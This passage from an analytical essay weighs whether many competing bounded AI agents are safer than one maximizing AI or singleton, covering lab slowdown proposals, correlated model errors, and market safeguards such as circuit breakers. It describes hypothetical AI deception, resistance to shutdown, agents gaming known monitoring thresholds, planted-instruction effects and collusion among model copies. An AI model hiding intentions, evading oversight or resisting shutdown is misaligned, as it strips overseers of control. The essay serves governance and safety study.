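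OpenAI has asked for something closer to an enforceable agreement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June, a week after a similar statement by Anthropic, OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that the labs may struggle to agree.

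On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so it is not a call to end the race. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledges a competitive disadvantage from its own pause and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass the check.

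An agreement also needs something that inspectors can measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki has suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A model that always considers four words equally likely, one of which is right, has a perplexity of four.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives an exact score, but a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could report a worse score than its model achieves, so inspectors would have to run the test themselves on the actual model. The score may also not reflect skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused. Perplexity would therefore have to be one test among several, as OpenAI proposes.

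OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documentation and embedded assessors would make a breach harder to hide, which matters because repeated play and fines both depend on detecting breaches.

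Competition law complicates any agreement among rivals to hold a limit. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

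The lawsuit is only an allegation, but the difficulty behind it is real. An agreement to keep check-ins doesn't set prices, and it may protect the public. But subscribers could wait longer for better models and have less to choose from, as they might under a cartel. If a government imposed the same limit by law, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, but Trump later told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

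In the check-in game, auditors provide information but impose no penalty. That could be enough if each developer would rather keep its safeguards as long as the others keep theirs, but not if a developer gains by dropping its safeguards while its rivals keep theirs, or if a developer that never signed takes the lead. All six companies are American, and Trump defended his refusal to slow down by saying that the US was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

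## Whether competing bounded agents are safer than one maximizing agent

Whoever enforced one set of limits on every AI developer in the world would be something like a single authority over AI. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a world order a *singleton* if one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so might a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine.

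A singleton need not maximize anything. Bostrom imagines a machine that only guarantees security and that people hardly notice in daily life. Comparing one maximizing AI with many bounded ones therefore varies both the number of agents and the limits on each. Some dangers depend on the number and others on the limits, so an argument for having one authority may not support having one maximizer.

### A wrong goal

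*The Polarity Problem* estimates that if one AI controls everything, the chance that the world is safe is roughly the chance that the AI is aligned. *The Polarity Problem* argues that with many AI systems, humanity may survive even if most are misaligned, as long as a critical mass is aligned.

Suppose there are 20 equally powerful systems and people are safe if at least five are aligned. The table shows the chance of safety.

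| Chance that a system is aligned | One system | Twenty independent systems | Twenty copies of one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 59% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Having many systems helps only if each is fairly likely to be aligned. If each has a 10 percent chance, twenty independent systems will include two aligned ones on average, which is too few, and a single system gives better odds. Copies of one system offer no more protection than that system alone, because either all of them are aligned or none is.

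The couriers' agents are less dangerous than the systems in the table. If a pricing agent has the wrong target, its mistake lasts for one week's price list, and customers can go to another company. But all three companies can share a wrong goal. None of them counts the exhaust from its vans as a cost, so having three companies instead of one does not make the air cleaner. Competition protects people much less from mistakes that are equally profitable for every company than from mistakes that differ between companies.

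### Deception and resistance to shutdown

A maximizing agent has a reason to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Bounded agents are clearly safer in this respect for as long as their limits last. A routing agent that will shut down in ten minutes, for example, has little use for a plan that takes a month.

Companies last much longer than their agents, and some people argue that they are already superintelligent maximizers. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Companies do far better than individuals at work that can be split into parallel pieces, and one engineer could not design an airliner as good as Boeing's best. But a company the size of Microsoft would probably have played Go in 2010 little better than its best player. *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* attributes this difference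 to specialization, which makes a group's intelligence superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design.

Companies also think no faster than their staff and show little interest in improving how they think. Their members want different things. An executive who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit. Even a tobacco company's employees might refuse to help turn the world, including themselves, into paperclips. Every company also faces governments, trading partners and other companies whose members are as intelligent as its own.

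Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* adds that economic theory does not predict that companies pursue any goal with perfect efficiency. If they did, anyone could get the best nuclear plant humans could imagine by paying a company under a well-designed contract.

These are good reasons to fear a superintelligent maximizer more than today's companies. Most of them weaken if AI takes over a company's work, because software can run faster than people and cooperate with exact copies of itself. It also may not refuse unethical work. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents with narrow jobs did their part without raising ethical concerns. An automated company would still face equally capable rivals, so people's safety would depend more on them.

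Shutting down the market would also be hard, even if none of the agents resisted. Each courier can switch off its own agents, but the other two would take over its deliveries within a day. The city could order all three to stop, but it would hesitate if its hospitals depended on the deliveries. A single AI could be shut down in fewer places, which is an advantage only if it doesn't resist.

### How independent the checks are

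Drexler argues in section 33 of his report that engineers will be able to run many different AI systems of similar ability and use some to manage others. This works best if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers each miss one dangerous plan in ten. All three will miss the same plan one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if their errors are identical, which is no improvement on a single adviser.

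Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much a crowd of language models is worth. If N agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the crowd is worth

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies of a small model called Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 forecasters. Adding copies barely helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, against 70.2 percent for one agent working alone.

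Models from four different families made less similar errors, with a correlation of 0.40. Ten agents with that correlation would provide as much information as 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, also lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model toward answers that people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 percent. Developers use preference training to make models helpful and well behaved, so improving each agent this way may also make the agents fail together. The questions may exaggerate the effect, because models learn many of the same misconceptions from the same texts.

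Buying models from different developers may diversify their behavior less than one would hope. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and two models from the same developer were not significantly more similar than two from different developers.

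If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always gave probabilities near 50% would both be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would be highly correlated even if they shared no reasoning.

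A better measure, used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is how often two models choose the same wrong answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong agreed about 60 percent of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. So models from different developers are partly independent, but their agreement is not strong confirmation that an answer is right.

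Agreement can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which language models traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when the researchers gave all the models eight comments in every round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error in markets with only language models reached five to seven times the baseline.

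That experiment is a harsh test. The comments told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so it partly measures obedience to a planted instruction, and all the language models in a given market were copies of one model. But three couriers could easily end up sharing a model too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can look best to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators would. Each courier has good reason to rent the best routing model. If all three rent the same one and it misreads a new road sign, all their vans may take the wrong road on the same morning. Competing for the best model would then have removed much of the independence that made competition between the companies a safeguard.

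### The time available for repairs

Bostrom describes how a world of many states limits the damage when one of them goes wrong. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and reformers can copy more successful neighbours. A bad singleton would have none of these outside influences, and it might last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every challenge from within.

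This is probably the best argument for keeping many powers, and it also applies to companies. If one courier's routing software is poor, its customers will leave, and its managers can study what the other two do better. But these corrections take time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, society "simply won't have time" for extended deliberation and slow trial and error. If customers need three months to notice a bad pricing agent and the company replaces its agent every month, they may leave because of an agent the company no longer uses.

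A single superintelligent maximizer would leave even less time to respond. Yudkowsky points out in his Arbital entry that it might act faster than people or companies can react. Bounded agents can also act very fast, but a failure is easier to contain if it starts in one company and the others don't share the fault.

If human influence declines slowly as institutions stop needing people's labour, there may never be an obvious moment to intervene. A single AI that took power openly would make the loss of influence obvious, though perhaps too late. A global authority that still answered to voters might stop a slow decline more easily than any one country could, since it would have no rivals to fall behind.

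### Races, war and harm that nobody pays for

The best argument for a single agency, or singleton, is that it can solve problems that rivals cannot solve separately. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a race to use up the resources of space, and evolution toward a world that nobody wants. A singleton could prevent that evolution by changing which traits help members of the population succeed.

This argument favours coordination under a good goal, but a maximizer may have a bad one. An AI that maximized the number of parcels delivered would prevent price wars between couriers, but it would have no reason to keep the air clean. It might pollute more than the three companies do, because it would waste less effort on competing and so deliver more parcels.

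The number of powers matters most when any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose each independent power has a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a war that destroys civilization. The chance of such a war over 50 years is about 5 percent with one power and about 63 percent with twenty. Adding powers raises the risk here because one failure is enough to kill everyone, whereas in the earlier table having many systems could help because a few aligned ones were enough to protect everyone.

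Trying to create a singleton could also start the war that the singleton was meant to prevent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that if one group seemed likely to take over the world, rival powers might attack first with the weapons they already have. Bostrom likewise accepts that creating a singleton by force could be damaging and risky. The essay adds that unipolar rule has historically been accompanied by totalitarianism and human rights abuses. This is a serious warning about concentrated power, but the evidence comes from governments that ruled only part of the world and had rivals. Those rivals sometimes helped end a tyranny, though the rivalry also led to war at times.

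In section 32 of his report, Drexler offers a way to live with unaligned superintelligent agents without putting one agent in charge. People would first use AI services to prepare defences, with teams designing possible attacks and trying to block them in simulations that favoured the attackers. The defenders would then build the successful defences with far more resources than the simulations had required. Afterwards, they would monitor untrustworthy actors' physical capabilities and intervene when these became threatening.

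Drexler's argument depends on the difference between being highly capable and being more capable than others. In Bostrom's terms, an agent has a "superpower" if its ability in some area, such as hacking, substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have each superpower. A superintelligent agent that arrived in a well-prepared world could have none, because the defenders would have comparable systems and more equipment.

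The plan depends on the defenders having enough time before a hostile agent appears, on their systems not sharing a weakness that the agent can exploit, and on somebody watching everyone and intervening. Drexler wants these security services to be impartial, and he acknowledges that this raises questions about law and enforcement that he doesn't answer. If one body ran them for the whole world, it would closely resemble the discreet enforcer that Bostrom imagined as a singleton. If several powers ran them, each would have to trust that the others' defences could not be used to attack.

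Drexler has three objections to the alternative, a value-aligned AI that rules the world. People could not agree on a definition of human values, nobody would trust a system to optimize the world, and powerful actors would try to stop it from taking control. The first two apply less to a singleton that only provides security, because it wouldn't have to decide what a good life is.

### Safeguards for a market of agents

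Tomašev and colleagues have made one of the most detailed proposals for governing many agents at once. Its four layers are market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

The first safeguard is insulation. Agents would trade in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Operators would define and monitor every channel in or out, and people would check outputs before they affected the real world. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that this creates a "leakage problem". The market is useful only if it can affect the world, for example by letting a routing agent send out a van, but any channel that allows this could also let something harmful out. Checking every output would also take about 83 people working at all times if agents made 10,000 deals an hour and each check took 30 seconds.

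The second safeguard is to change the agents' financial incentives. When one agent fills a shared database with repetitive summaries, the others get worse search results. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95 percent redundant and a low fee for something new. A tiny tax on messages between agents could discourage them from flooding one another with offers. An agent might also have to leave a deposit before accepting a high-stakes task, and would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent.

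Tomašev and colleagues note that safety checks could make careful agents more expensive and put them at a disadvantage. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. This could work where the buyer bears the risk, such as when a hospital pays extra for a courier that never loses blood samples. But the hospital has little reason to pay extra for a courier that pollutes less on streets the hospital doesn't use.

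Circuit breakers are the proposal's closest equivalent to an off switch for a market. If trading suddenly accelerated or one group seized most of the computing power, the system would first slow the agents involved and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. Stopping one agent might not be enough, because it could have delegated parts of its task to others, so overseers would have to track everything it had delegated. The exact triggers would have to stay secret, since capable agents could learn to remain just below a known limit.

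Regulators would provide the outermost layer. They would need to know whom to hold responsible for harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that this is difficult because AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge, so it may be unclear which AI did the damage. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. A court could then make a courier company pay without deciding which of its thousand pricing agents was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues also include in this layer insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents can gather, and common international standards.

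One argument is that a market may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than an AI's reasoning. This is plausible for fraud and theft, but observing transactions helps less with tacit collusion, where every price is public and the sellers send each other no messages.

The four layers are meant to catch one another's failures. If each missed one attack in ten and their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would get through. Tomašev and colleagues say their defences depend on failures being largely uncorrelated. But they also propose using AI to judge contracts, monitor the market and search for weaknesses. If those systems run on the same model as the agents they check, the share of attacks that gets through could be much closer to one in ten. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that shared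 errors can undermine AI evaluators.

Somebody also has to run the register of identities and the pause button. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture this infrastructure. Whoever controlled it for the whole economy would have a good part of a singleton's power, so these safeguards bring back some of the danger of having one ruler.

### Rules that survive rivalry between countries

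Governments already have simpler ways to change what competition rewards. Suppose each parcel delivered by diesel van does €0.30 of harm to residents, and an electric van costs €0.20 more per parcel. Without a tax, a courier that switches loses money on every parcel and may lose customers. If the city taxes diesel deliveries at €0.30 a parcel, the electric courier becomes €0.10 cheaper than its rivals, and the same competitive pressure now spreads electric vans through the city.

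A tax works only on harm the city can measure, and it gives companies a reason to switch to practices whose harm isn't taxed. Liability can cover harm nobody foresaw, but it applies only after the damage is done, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A cap sets a maximum in advance, for example 1,000 diesel deliveries a day. Caps are therefore better suited to dangers where one mistake can't be undone, and taxes to dangers where going slightly over the intended level does only slightly more damage.

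Rivalry between countries affects some of these tools more than others. Companies can't easily escape the city's diesel tax or its ban on night deliveries by moving abroad. A large country can also require foreign companies to meet its standards if they want to sell there. A tax on the computing that pricing agents use is easier to escape, but the government could tax the use of AI services at home, including foreign ones, instead of their production.

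Caps on the most capable models are the hardest to keep. A country that fears a rival's army may see its own restraint as a danger, and neither taxes nor liability at home will slow the rival. These caps probably need a treaty with inspections. Tomašev and colleagues also call for international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents. A singleton would not have this problem, because no other country could attract the developers it restricted.

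### Whether many powers would stay many

Competition could turn many bounded agents into one maximizer, so people may not be able to choose one arrangement and keep it, as the comparison so far has assumed. First, companies that loosen their agents' limits would grow faster than the others, as Hendrycks expects. Then one of those companies would get so far ahead that it no longer had serious rivals.

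The second step requires *increasing returns*, meaning a company's advantage grows with its size. A courier with more parcels has more data for its routing agent and shorter distances between stops. Suppose two couriers share a market, and the difference between their annual growth rates is half the difference between their market shares. With shares of 51 and 49 percent, the larger one grows one percentage point faster. After about 17 years, it has 90 percent of the market and grows 40 points faster. If the effect were five times as strong, it would reach 90 percent in less than three and a half years.

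One AI developer could also pull far ahead of the others. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky considers a leading project whose nearest rival is two months behind. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles once a year, the leader is only 12 percent ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 400. Drexler concedes in section 34 of his report that if progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that developers keep to themselves, it could concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader.

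Opposing forces could keep the market divided. If the couriers can copy each other's routing software within a week, a better model gives nobody a lasting lead. Competition authorities can block mergers, and customers may not want to depend on one supplier. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". But *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which compares a world ruled by one AI with a world of many, describes the second only as a "stable-ish equilibrium" or a long period.

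Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He points to a trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states and nation-states to multinational organizations. This is weak evidence, because the trend has not run in one direction. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up. His stronger reason is that a power with a decisive technological lead could stop everyone else from catching up, perhaps permanently.

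A world of many powers is therefore less stable than a singleton. It can become a singleton through one success, and a singleton might never break up unless it chose to. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

### The assumptions that favour each

Competing bounded agents are safer if they stay bounded under competition, if their mistakes differ enough for some agents to catch others' errors, and if people have time to repair what goes wrong. The case is strongest where harm is local and reversible, as with a bad price list, and where the law makes companies pay for the damage they do. None of this requires people to work out how to give an AI the right goal for the whole world.

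The case that a single maximizing agent is safer requires stronger assumptions than the case for competing bounded agents. The single agent must be very likely to have a good goal, or must let people correct it, and it must come to power without provoking a war. The dangers it prevents must also be ones that any one power could cause alone, such as a war that ends civilization. If its goal is wrong, having no rivals to oppose it makes things worse.

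If the limits on competing agents don't last, several companies could end up running open-ended AI systems. This could combine the dangers of competition with those of a single maximizing agent, since each system would have a reason to resist shutdown and all of them would be racing. The systems might still check one another for a while, but copies of one model might cooperate more easily with each other than with people.

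A fourth arrangement, which avoids some of these problems, is for many companies to use bounded agents under one public authority with a narrow mandate, such as enforcing caps on dangerous capabilities. The city already regulates the couriers this way by banning night deliveries and letting the companies compete on everything else. No such authority over AI exists between countries, and creating one would require rival countries to give real power to a body meant to restrain them.
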